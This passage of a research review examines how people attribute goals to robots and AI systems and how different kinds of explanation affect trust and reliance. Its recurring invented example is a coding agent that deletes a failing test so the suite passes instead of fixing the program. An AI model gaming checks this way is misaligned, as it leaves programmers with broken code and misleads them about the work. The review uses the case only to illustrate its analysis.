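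### Answers in people's own words

Open-ended questions avoid suggesting answers to people. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each participant saw one of three robots, listed here with their human-likeness scores out of 100 from a database of robot pictures: Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm with a gripper (about 10); Nao, a humanoid (46); and Nadine, which looks very like a woman (97). Participants then read ten of 26 actions, such as suggesting a nearby café, and wrote down why the robot did each one.

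Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as thinking, perceiving or desiring. They classed 64% of the explanations this way for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The trend is statistically significant but weak (a rank correlation of 0.18), and they call the study exploratory and did not correct for running many tests. Explanations by desire didn't vary detectably with appearance. People were more likely to mention scanning or sensors when explaining the Toyota robot, but they mentioned programming about equally often for all three.

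People expect even a robot that looks like an appliance to explain itself in terms of what it knows, notices and wants. According to Kopecka and Such, *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) similarly found that people explain the intentional actions of robots, like those of humans, by beliefs, desires and the causal history of reasons.

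The high percentages depend partly on how answers are counted. Kopecka and Such followed Malle in treating a bare purpose as a desire, so "To keep the plant healthy" counts as attributing a desire to the robot. They also counted "The fridge was empty" as attributing perception, reasoning that the robot must have noticed. By that rule, someone who says the heating came on because the room was cold has attributed perception to a thermostat. If the participant had written that the robot's sensors detected an empty fridge, the answer would have counted as non-anthropomorphic, although it describes the same event. Also, the explanation people expect from a robot may not be what they think happened. They may just assume that a company would make a household robot talk that way.

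### A parking space and ten dollars

People may be especially ready to look for a motive when a system does something odd. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) tested this with an offer that seems too good. They use "phantom costs" to mean the hidden motives and risks that people infer from an unreasonably generous offer that comes without an explanation. American participants (664 in the analysis) imagined driving through a city centre looking for a parking space when someone or something called out and offered them one. Half were also offered $10 to park there.

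The offer came from one of five robots or from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The robots ranged from Jibo, which scores about 1 out of 100 for human-likeness, to Geminoid, a close copy of Ishiguro. Participants decided whether to park, wrote down why they thought the offer had been made, and rated how strongly they suspected hidden reasons or something wrong with the space.

Adding the money raised suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale, and suspicious participants were less likely to park. The man aroused the most suspicion, followed by Geminoid. The other four robots aroused less and did not differ from one another.

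In their written answers, almost everyone explained the man's offer by his beliefs, desires or intentions, and only two people gave a mechanistic explanation. People gave fewer mental explanations for each of the five robots than for the man, with no reliable difference between the robots. But when a robot offered money as well, people gave more mental explanations and fewer mechanistic ones. This held even for Jibo, although Lebrun and colleagues had thought that a machine-like robot's generosity might look like an error, as it would if a vending machine handed out extra snacks.

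It is less clear that oddness was the reason. Paying a stranger to park is odd, but it is also a familiar kind of trick, and most people know that someone who pays them to do something usually wants it done. A robot that offered the space while driving in circles would be at least as odd, and people would probably call it broken. A fairer study of oddness would include a strange act that benefits nobody. In the invented case, deleting the test is more like offering money than driving in circles, because somebody might want the result. A programmer who finds the test deleted is likely to ask what the agent was after, but would be unlikely to ask that if the agent had repaired the program.

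Lebrun and colleagues predicted that participants who saw an agent as more human would be more suspicious, but those who gave higher overall scores for anthropomorphism were less suspicious. Much of this is due to the scale, which adds ratings of how friendly, trustworthy, rational and alive the agent seems and subtracts points for creepiness, so a high score partly means that the participant liked and trusted the agent. When the researchers analysed these ratings separately, participants were slightly more suspicious of agents that seemed more alive and considerably more suspicious of those that seemed creepier, but less suspicious of those that seemed friendlier or more rational. Participants gave the ratings after hearing the offer, so their suspicion could also have lowered the scores.

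It is also unclear whose motives people suspected. Judging by the published statistics, about 110 participants thought a person was controlling the robot remotely. Their suspicion of that person rose almost point for point with their suspicion of the robot and its offer. For these participants, "it wants me to park there" may have meant that the person controlling it wanted them to. Lebrun and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a human or robot sales agent offered a car at a discount. Participants suspected both the agent and its manager of ulterior motives, whether or not they had read that the agent was autonomous. Similarly, a user who complains that a commercial AI system is trying to sell something may mean that the company is.

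Lebrun and colleagues also classified explanations differently from Kopecka and Such. They treated "doing its job" as mechanistic, even though the phrase states a purpose and would give a reason if said of a human parking attendant. They also classed references to programming as mechanistic, though they mention an earlier study whose coders had treated such references as describing intentional behaviour. Readers therefore can't compare the 64% to 74% of Kopecka and Such with the 40.73 of Marchesi and colleagues to work out how often people explain robots by goals. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same rule applies to every robot.

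### Goals without feelings

People can attribute goals to a robot without saying that it is conscious. Of the 1,888 elements that Kopecka and Such coded in their participants' explanations, four cited a feeling, for example that the robot was fed up with being indoors. Household chores don't call for much emotion, so this is weak evidence, but other studies have also found that people attribute only some mental states to robots. Thellman and Ziemke report that Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people attribute memory, planning and thought to robots, but not fear, pain or pleasure. They also report that Sytsma and Machery (2010) found a different division. Participants in that study were willing to say that a robot could see red or smell a banana, but not that it had states that feel good or bad, such as pain and anger.

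Both findings imply that people can deny that a machine feels anything and still explain its behavior by its goals. Surveying people about whether they think a chatbot is conscious therefore doesn't show whether they think it has goals of its own.

Applying these findings to language models takes some guesswork. A language model has no face or gripper, though appearance made no detectable difference to how often people cited a robot's desires. It can converse, which Kopecka and Such name as another possible source of human-likeness and leave to future research. Unlike the silent robots in the photographs, it can also explain its own actions with sentences that begin "I wanted to". That might make people readier to attribute goals to it, but it might also make them more suspicious of the explanation if they think the company trained it to talk like that.

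### Do people mean it?

Thellman and Ziemke separate four questions that researchers tend to conflate: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people attribute to them, and whether attributing mental states helps people predict what robots will do. In their view, people can attribute a goal to a robot without taking a position on whether the goal is real. For example, someone watching Donald Duck chase the chipmunks that stole his popcorn explains the chase by his anger while knowing that Donald is a drawing. They knew of no evidence that believing the mental states are real changes how people predict behaviour. Dennett takes much the same position.

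They also cite a 2008 study by Fussell and colleagues as evidence that a person may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind. The description may still have been literal. People know that robots aren't supposed to have minds, and a direct question reminds them of it, so the denial could be the less sincere of the two. Kopecka and Such lean towards this interpretation of their own results, suggesting that people may attribute mental capacities to robots automatically and become more cautious when they stop to think. The words that their participants chose to describe the Toyota robot don't settle whether people mean such explanations literally. Many were words for machines, such as "programmed" and "digital", though most of the explanations for the same robot implied a mind.

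If goal talk is a tool for prediction, it should improve predictions, but Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that researchers had hardly tested whether it does. They propose adapting the false-belief task from developmental psychology. Suppose a robot sees its owner put the keys in a drawer, and the owner moves them to a shelf after the robot leaves the room. To predict where the robot will look, people have to consider where it believes the keys are, because the keys are no longer where it last saw them. Their answers would show whether they use a robot's supposed beliefs to predict its behavior, and comparing those answers with what the real robot does would show whether they are right. A correct prediction still wouldn't show whether they thought the robot really had the belief.

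Another view is that people treat a robot as a depiction of an agent, like a puppet or a character in a play. An audience can correctly say that Hamlet wants revenge without supposing that the actor wants to kill anybody, and they know throughout that someone wrote the part. Participants who thought of a person controlling the parking robot were doing something similar. The coding agent is a harder case, because it deleted a real test and the programmer has to deal with the loss. A defender of this view could reply that a puppet can also knock over a real glass, and that the deletion is real but the agent's wanting is only depicted.

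Both views assume that people can attribute a goal to something without believing that it has one, but there is an argument against this assumption. People can attribute goals silently, so attributing a goal must be more than saying a sentence. The obvious alternative is that it means believing the agent has the goal. People can speak figuratively, but it is hard to see what believing something figuratively would mean. So if a colleague says that the agent wanted the test suite to pass, but doesn't believe it, then on this argument the colleague has not attributed a goal to the agent. The colleague is either using the words to express some other belief or supposing the goal to make a prediction, as a mathematician may suppose a premise without believing it.

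Thellman and Ziemke could answer that this supposing is what they mean by attributing, in which case the disagreement is largely about the word "attributing". Even then, we would not know what people have in mind when they give a goal-based explanation, because none of the four experiments with Ellis, iCub, the household robots and the parking space was designed to find out. Participants could have given the same answers whether they thought that a robot literally wanted something, that its program made "wants" a fair description, or that the word was merely convenient.

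People who say a coding agent has the goal of making tests pass can mean different things, and they would differ in what evidence would change their minds. Suppose researchers examined the agent's model and found nothing inside it that tracked whether tests pass. Someone who thought the agent literally had that goal would probably have to reconsider, and so would someone who meant that some internal state played the role of a goal. Someone who only wanted to predict the agent could keep talking about its goal as long as the predictions worked. Asking people whether they would withdraw an explanation after such a finding should therefore reveal more than asking whether an AI system "really" has goals, because many of them already know how they are supposed to answer that second question.

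## Which explanations of an AI system's behaviour do people rate as best?

People give similarly high ratings to explanations that mention what a system was trying to do and those that mention what it was responding to. Most people prefer a combination of the two to either alone. Counterfactual explanations were rated lowest in a study of driving but highest in a study of a simple app. It is hard to tell from these results how much people care about goals themselves, because explanations that mention a goal usually differ from the alternatives in other ways too.

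### Fourteen traffic scenes

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected explanations from one group of Americans and ratings from another. The 54 writers each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic from above, in which a blue car did something that might need explaining. In one, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. For each animation, the writers described what the car did, explained why it "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal" (the goal-based question), explained how the scene had influenced it (the mechanistic question), and suggested changes to the scene that would make it act differently (the counterfactual question).

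Another 382 people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the answers. The plain descriptions were not rated. Participants marked each answer from 1 to 5 for how satisfying it was, how complete it seemed and whether it had enough detail, and the researchers averaged the three marks into a quality score. Participants also judged how much each answer was about the car's goals, other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They counted the causes it mentioned and said whether it helped them judge when to trust the car. Each of the 986 answers received five to seven sets of ratings.

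Goal-based answers scored higher for quality than counterfactual ones (β = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and so did mechanistic answers (β = 0.10, 0.05 to 0.14). β is the estimated gap between two kinds of answer after allowing for differences between scenes, answers and raters. Both gaps are small, whether read as points on the scale or as standard deviations. Careful answers of any kind scored well above careless answers of any other kind. For the scene with the pedestrians, the published examples of goal-based answers range from 4.8, for one about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, down to 2.06, for "It just followed the directions". The counterfactual examples range from 4.33 to 2.13.

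The raters' judgement of how much an answer was about goals predicted its quality better than any of their other judgements. Gyevnar and colleagues checked this by removing one judgement at a time from a statistical model, which fitted worst without the judgement about goals. They conclude that people like goal-based explanations of autonomous driving best, and suggest that designers might prioritise them.

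### Is it the goals that people like?

The comparison between goal-based and mechanistic answers counts against that conclusion. Raters found more about goals in the answers to the goal-based question, so if mentioning goals makes an explanation better, those answers should have scored higher than the mechanistic ones. The two scored about the same. Raters also liked hearing about other road users, whom the goal-based answers mentioned less, so a gain and a loss may have cancelled out. But that would mean people like hearing about both goals and other road users, which isn't a preference for goals over mechanisms.

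The link between goal content and quality is only a correlation. The same person made both judgements about the same answer, so a rater who liked an answer may have marked it generously for everything. Quality also rose with the number of causes, with mentions of other road users and of the road, and with length, which could be because some writers took more trouble. Goals had a stronger link to quality than the other two kinds of content. However, Gyevnar and colleagues split mechanistic content into two judgements, one about other road users and one about the road, and the comparison they report removes only one of these at a time. Removing both together would have been fairer.

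Going by the raters' judgements, 719 of the 986 answers (73%) also mixed at least two kinds of explanation. One writer explained that the car saw the crossing, slowed down, and stopped for the pedestrians to cross, which gives both a cause and a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that people naturally explain things this way and that a cleaner separation would be less realistic. They are probably right, but researchers could test more directly whether adding a goal improves an explanation by writing the same answer with and without the goal and showing each version to different people.

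Goals may also have scored well because the writers knew where the blue car was going and the raters did not, so an answer that mentioned the destination gave raters new information. A passenger in a self-driving car usually knows the destination already, having chosen it.

The effect on trust was even smaller. Goal-based and mechanistic explanations both scored 0.04 higher than counterfactual ones, but the interval for goal-based explanations (−0.01 to 0.09) includes zero. A high rating on this question meant that the explanation helped people judge when to trust the car, not that they trusted it more.

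Gyevnar and colleagues also report that describing the car as autonomous made no difference. They told half of the writers that it was a "self-driving car" and called it just a "car" for the others, and the two sets of answers scored alike for quality and goal content. This suggests that writers mention goals about as readily for a self-driving car as for an ordinary one, which fits the similar explanations that students gave for Ellis the robot and Ellis the woman. But the result can't show that people judge explanations of humans and machines alike, because the raters all answered questions about a "self-driving car" and had no reason to imagine a human driver.

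Writers mentioned goals even when their task was only to describe. Of 361 descriptions, 138 (38%) contained a phrase such as "in order to" or "waited to". The researchers' list of phrases was broad, though, and included "had to", which can express a constraint rather than a purpose.

### Why counterfactual explanations won elsewhere

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found that people preferred counterfactual explanations to mechanistic ones. In their first experiment, which had 177 participants, two groups saw 16 decisions by an app that predicts whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the person's weight and gender, how much they drank, for how long, and whether they had eaten. One group read a counterfactual explanation of each decision, for example that Zoe would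 have been over the limit if she had drunk more. The other group read a mechanistic explanation, for example that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units of alcohol. Two further groups judged the same cases presented as decisions about whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe to handle. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful for both alcohol and chemicals.

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the system's complexity explains the difference. The app applies simple rules, whereas people may take the intentional stance towards a car in traffic and want to hear its reasons. That could be right, but nobody has varied complexity while holding everything else constant, and the two studies differ in other ways that matter at least as much.

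Celar and Byrne wrote their explanations in matched pairs about the same feature of the same case. The drivers' explanations came from people answering different questions, and the counterfactual question asked for changes to the scene, not for an explanation. One writer replied that the car could have kept going and might have hit the pedestrians. Raters scored this reply 2.13 for how well it explained the car's behaviour.

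The app also has only two possible decisions, so its users all had the same alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. Anyone who asks why Zoe was under the limit must want to know why she wasn't over it, and the counterfactual answers that question. A car could do many other things, so the people watching it did not all have the same foil. Telling someone that the car would have driven on if there had been no pedestrians doesn't help if they wondered why it slowed down before the corner.

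The app study didn't include goal-based explanations. It compared counterfactuals only with statements such as "because she drank few units", which don't specify how many units count as few. Celar and Byrne note that their counterfactuals use comparative terms ("fewer") while the other explanations use absolute ones ("few"). They don't regard this as a flaw, because counterfactuals by nature compare reality with an alternative. But a reader may find "fewer" more helpful simply because all the cases were close to the limit, where a small change could reverse the decision.

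A counterfactual can also contain a reason. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example that if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians. This changes the car's action rather than the event that prompted it, so it shows the purpose of the stop. They asked the writers only for changes to the scene, so the low scores may be weak evidence about counterfactuals that change the action.

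The preference in the app study wasn't very stable either. It narrowly missed statistical significance in a second experiment with 173 people (p = 0.068), and it disappeared in two further experiments where the app got every decision wrong.

### Reading an explanation off a goal tree

The explanations of the blue car were guesses by people who watched it. Some programs can supply explanations from the inside. A BDI agent is a program built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and its programmers often arrange its goals in a goal tree, which breaks each goal down into smaller goals and finally into actions. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of getting coffee at a university:

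- **Get coffee** (choose one option)
  - **From the kitchen**, if a staff card is available: get a card, go to the kitchen, make the coffee. To get a card, the agent chooses between its own, if it has one, and a colleague's, if a colleague is available.
  - **From Ann's office**, if Ann is there: go to the office, take a coffee pod, make the coffee.
  - **From the shop**, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee.

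Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Ann is out, the agent has money, and a colleague could have lent it a card. Somebody asks why it fetched its own card. To answer, the program starts at that action and moves up the tree, collecting desires, beliefs and what Malle calls valuings, which are reasons that express liking or disliking for an action or its outcome.

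The desires are the goals above the action. The program skips any goal that is only a choice between options, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". The beliefs are the conditions that made the chosen route possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other routes. When the agent passed over an available option, the program adds a valuing, which states that the agent preferred the option it took. The resulting explanation has six parts.

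Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extends the method to questions that name a foil, such as "Why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?" The program finds the point in the tree where the two actions part, which here is the choice of card, and drops everything that belongs higher up. Only two of the six parts remain:

| Part of the full explanation | Where it comes from | Kept in the shorter answer? |
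|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | Condition for using it | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Condition for the kitchen option | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Failed condition for the office option | No |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Open option not taken | Yes |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Open option not taken | No |

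How much this shortens an explanation depends on the foil. If the questioner asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the two actions diverge at the top of the tree, so the same rules remove nothing. The answer would still include the fact that Ann was out, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop. In bigger trees, however, the rules can shorten explanations considerably. When Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

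The earlier version of the method also explains preparatory steps and failed attempts. An agent that paid at the shop can explain that it needed to pay to get coffee. If it reached Ann's office just after she left for a meeting and then went to the shop, it can add that it tried to get coffee from her machine and failed.

If the coding agent from the invented case were a BDI agent, its tree might contain the goal of getting the test suite to pass, with repairing the program and deleting the failing test as two options. The programmer could then ask why it deleted the test instead of repairing the program. The answer would leave out the goal, because both options serve it. The explanation would be that the agent was able to delete the test and preferred that option, perhaps because it was quicker, and this is much closer to what the programmer wanted to know.

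Such an explanation is faithful to the agent's choice because the tree it describes also produced the action. But it doesn't explain why the agent prefers deleting to repairing, because it goes no further back than the tree. In a BDI agent, a programmer set that preference. A language model has no such tree to describe, and whether its account of its own behaviour is faithful is a separate question.

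### Goals, beliefs and preferences

A goal tree can supply several reasons for an action, so designers have to decide which ones to show people. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) used a goal tree to write explanations of a household robot's actions, and asked 468 people in the UK how useful the explanations were. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions, each with one explanation. Seven explanations gave the belief that prompted the action, seven gave the goal, seven gave both, and seven only restated the action. For example, the belief given for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime.

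Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and each kind could score up to 49 in total. The median total was 42 for the combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for the restatements. 64% of participants gave the combined explanations the highest total, or tied for highest.

The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant in this analysis. Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for the restatements from that person's other three scores, to allow for some people rating everything highly, and report that beliefs were now rated significantly higher than goals. The subtraction can't explain the change, because the test compares only the order in which each person ranked the explanations, and taking the same number away from all three scores leaves that order the same. The result probably became significant because the second analysis left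 out the restatements, which makes the same difference in ranks easier to detect. People may well find beliefs slightly more useful than goals, but both analyses rest on the same evidence.

People might prefer to be told a system's belief rather than its goal because the belief is harder to work out for themselves. Kopecka and colleagues, following Malle, explain that people can usually guess a goal from the action but find beliefs harder to infer. Someone who sees a robot cooking, for example, can work out that it means to feed somebody. It is less clear why people liked the combination of goal and belief best. They may have wanted the goal as well as the belief, or they may just have preferred two pieces of information to one. An explanation with two beliefs and no goal would have helped to separate these possibilities.

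In the coffee experiments, Winikoff and colleagues described the scenario to 109 people, told them which coffee the agent got, and had them rank five explanations. People ranked two of them above the rest. One gave a specific preference, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The other combined a preference with beliefs, such as that this was the best coffee available and that the agent had no money. The explanation that gave a goal and an enabling belief ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room") ranked below both.

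That explanation resembles the combined explanations that people rated best in the robot study, which included no explanations based on preferences. It is weak in the coffee scenario because the agent wants coffee wherever it gets it, so the goal can't explain why it chose one source over another. A preference can explain that choice.

Winikoff and colleagues repeated the exercise with a scenario about a software personal assistant. Again, preferences had the strongest association with a high ranking, and people also favoured explanations that included beliefs and desires. They did not favour links, which are statements that the agent did one thing in order to be able to do another. However, only one of the five explanations included links, and it was also the only one with all four kinds of reason, so people may have disliked its length rather than the links.

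### Does a full explanation beat a shorter one, or none?

Winikoff's study of contrastive explanations had 104 participants after he excluded careless and inconsistent responses. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, another received shorter, contrastive ones, and the third received none. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

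People preferred the short, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. What each explanation included may account for the difference. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the short explanation was that it had no mixer. People preferred this to the full one, which unnecessarily added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the short explanation was that it had a spatula. This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment. The full explanation covered the timing by mentioning that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants had a different foil, or alternative action, in mind from the one the program assumed, and recommends letting users state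 the foil themselves.

The short explanation of the drone's trip to a charging station had a similar problem. According to this explanation, the drone went there instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. Only the full version mentioned that the battery was low.

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full group did. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The evidence on other measures is weaker. People who received contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, and were more confident that it had acted correctly in two. With that many tests, a few such results could easily be due to chance.

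Full explanations did no better than no explanation. Median trust without explanations was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, higher than with full explanations, but not significantly. In two of the six scenarios, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received a full one. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation on either measure.

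Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. In at least two scenarios, a simpler possible reason is a mismatch between the full explanation and the scenario. The drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation included the statement that its task was to guide a responder. The contrastive version left this statement out. Participants who noticed the mismatch would have had good reason to doubt the drone, however long the explanation was.

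These results are compatible with the success of the combined explanations in the robot study. Those gave one goal and one belief, whereas Winikoff's full explanations listed three to seven reasons, some of them almost repeating each other. The household robot's users also compared all four kinds of explanation as they went along, while the people who rated their trust in the drone had seen at most one kind by then. Explanations seem to benefit from a useful second reason, but not from a list of everything the program considered.

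### Liking an explanation and being able to predict the system

Ratings partly reflect what people already think of the system. In the household robot study, participants with a more positive attitude towards the robot gave higher ratings to all four kinds of explanation, including those that only restated the action. Winikoff also found that people who trusted technology in general had more trust in both the pancake robot and the drone.

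A better test of an explanation is whether people can then predict what the system will do. Celar and Byrne gave their participants 16 new cases without the app's decisions and asked what it would decide. Those who had read the counterfactuals had found them more helpful, but they predicted no better than those who had read the other explanations. On average, participants were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% of the time about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Celar and Byrne report that an earlier study by Warren and colleagues also found people more satisfied by counterfactuals but no more accurate.

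Counterfactuals did help in the second experiment, where participants decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. People who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app's verdicts more often. But counterfactuals did better in only eight of the 16 cases, and the other explanations did better in six. Any mention of the bad outcome seems to have helped, and counterfactuals mentioned it in safe cases ("would have been over the limit if..."), while ordinary explanations mentioned it in unsafe ones ("was over the limit because...").

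The experiments with the faulty app are more worrying for anyone who has to oversee a system. Participants saw 16 wrong decisions about alcohol, with explanations that fit those decisions, such as that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. They rated these explanations as unhelpful. Yet their predictions matched the app's next decisions only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, because they mostly expected it to give the correct answer. They seem to have noticed that the explanations were bad without concluding that the app would keep behaving as they described. Whether people follow wrong advice is a separate question, but someone who makes this mistake about a system will be poorly prepared to check it.

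People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has worked. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people used explanations from several methods to try to work out which goal a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) was pursuing in the video game Pacman. Participants were often highly overconfident, and their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. Their ratings of how easily they could identify the goal and understand the explanations were unrelated to their accuracy.

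Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between asking people to predict an agent's next action and asking them to identify its goal. They point out that an explanation containing the goal would give away the answer to the second question. Researchers who want to know whether a goal-based explanation improves understanding therefore have to ask about actions.

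Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that their driving study leaves this open. They suspect that people like goal-based explanations because goals stay the same when circumstances change, much as Lombrozo and Carey proposed that people value explanations they can apply to new cases. A car heading for the station will presumably still go there if a road is closed. Researchers could test this by giving people different explanations of a car's route, closing a road and asking where the car will go next. People who had read about its destination should predict best. If the researchers instead removed the pedestrians from a crossing, people who had read that the car would have driven on if nobody had been crossing should predict best.

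Similarly, a programmer who knows the coding agent's goal can predict that it will keep trying if the test files are locked, but not how. The counterfactual about a read-only file explains what the agent would do in that case, but is little help in predicting what it would do if it could edit the settings that decide which tests run.

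## Does attributing goals lead people to trust AI systems too much, or to blame them?

A programmer who thinks the coding agent is trying to repair the program may accept its next change without reading it. If that change deletes another test, the programmer may also blame the agent rather than its developers. Critics of human-like language about AI worry about both outcomes. So far, there is little evidence that attributing goals to a system makes people rely on it too much. People do blame AI systems, though generally less than they would blame a human for the same act. How much they blame a system depends on whether they think it chose the harmful act and knew about the harm.

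### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses research on how people work with machines to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A manager can distrust a chatbot and still paste its figures into a report. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) contrasts over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong, with under-reliance, which means rejecting its output when it is right. Too much trust is not the only cause of over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people may also follow a system by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

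The trust ratings in the driving study only record what people said about a car none of them rode in. People's stated trust and their behavior can change separately. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers to scholarly evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less with this interface than with a simpler one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance, and several had too little time to edit much.

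An invented example shows why researchers need to look at right and wrong advice separately. A chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and for each one a user either accepts its answer or gives the opposite answer. Explanations make the user more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User's score if the chatbot gets 70 right | User's score if it gets 50 right |
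|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 40% | 67 | 65 |
| With explanations | 90% | 70% | 72 | 60 |

Over-reliance rises from 40% to 70% with either chatbot. But the user's score improves with the better chatbot, which gives more right answers to accept, and falls with the worse one. Reporting only how often people agreed with the chatbot would hide this difference.

### When explanations support a wrong answer

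Explanations led people to trust ChatGPT too much in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. When its first answer was right, they ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed with it in 9 of 13 cases and were about as confident as when it was right. Several said they judged an answer by how well ChatGPT explained it.

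In the main experiment, each participant answered eight questions with the help of a made-up system called Theta, which was right half the time. Each of its answers came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

Checking sources may protect people somewhat. In the preliminary study, participants gave a correct final answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those. In four other cases, they checked sources but still accepted a wrong answer. The study was too small to show how much checking helps.

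Explanations don't always persuade people. *The Decision to Verify* describes a 2024 study in which some people hesitated to accept predictions from a model that was substantially more accurate than humans, even though the predictions came with explanations.

Theta's explanations gave evidence for its answers and did not mention goals. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example, it answered no and explained that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. An explanation like "it was trying to answer accurately" would not give the reader such evidence. The experiment therefore shows that plausible evidence can lead people to accept wrong answers, but it does not show that goal-based explanations do the same.

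### Who takes a chatbot's advice?

People may also rely on a system because of the kind of mind they think it has. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two groups. Those for intelligence, such as memory, knowing and planning, averaged 59, while those for experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12.

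The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, so the researchers could control its accuracy.

When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often. Belief that ChatGPT was conscious had a very weak negative correlation with switching (r = −0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. But people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25). From these trust ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that believing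 a chatbot is conscious makes people more likely to follow its advice.

These results provide little direct evidence about whether people attribute goals to ChatGPT. Planning, choosing and deciding all counted towards intelligence, but no question was about whether ChatGPT wanted or intended anything. Memory and knowledge also counted, and they are much more obviously relevant to whether a chatbot knows the population of Germany. People can rely on ChatGPT as they would on an encyclopaedia, without thinking that it is trying to do anything.

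The study also measured reliance in general, not over-reliance. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice and 63.1% afterwards, because the advice was about as accurate as they were. With only two possible answers, every switch turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so these averages imply that nearly half the switches were mistakes. The reported correlations combine good and bad switches, so they can't show whether people who think ChatGPT is intelligent are worse at spotting bad advice or just take more advice of every kind.

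They also can't show that the ratings caused the switching. About half the participants gave their ratings before the advice task and half afterwards, and ratings of intelligence were similar in both groups, so the task itself probably did little to change them. But participants' earlier experience of ChatGPT could still explain both the ratings and the switching, since someone who has found it useful may both call it intelligent and take its advice.

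### Does changing the description change trust?

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which description of a system people see. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of AI products and wrote two short descriptions of each, one in human-like language and one in plainer terms. The human-like versions used words for thinking, agency, biology or communication. Across two studies, 954 people chose between two products, one described in human-like language and the other in plainer terms.

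When asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. If the choices are independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a large overall effect is unlikely. People also picked the product with the human-like description 51% of the time when asked which would give better output for users in general.

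Human-like language seemed to help some products and harm others. The words closest to goal attribution are those for agency, such as "monitor" and "choose". When these words described vehicles and drones, participants chose the human-like descriptions for personal use 47% of the time, compared with 55% in the second study, where the words described recommender systems and personal assistants. People may like the idea of an assistant that chooses things but not a drone that does. However, Inie and colleagues ran many comparisons, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

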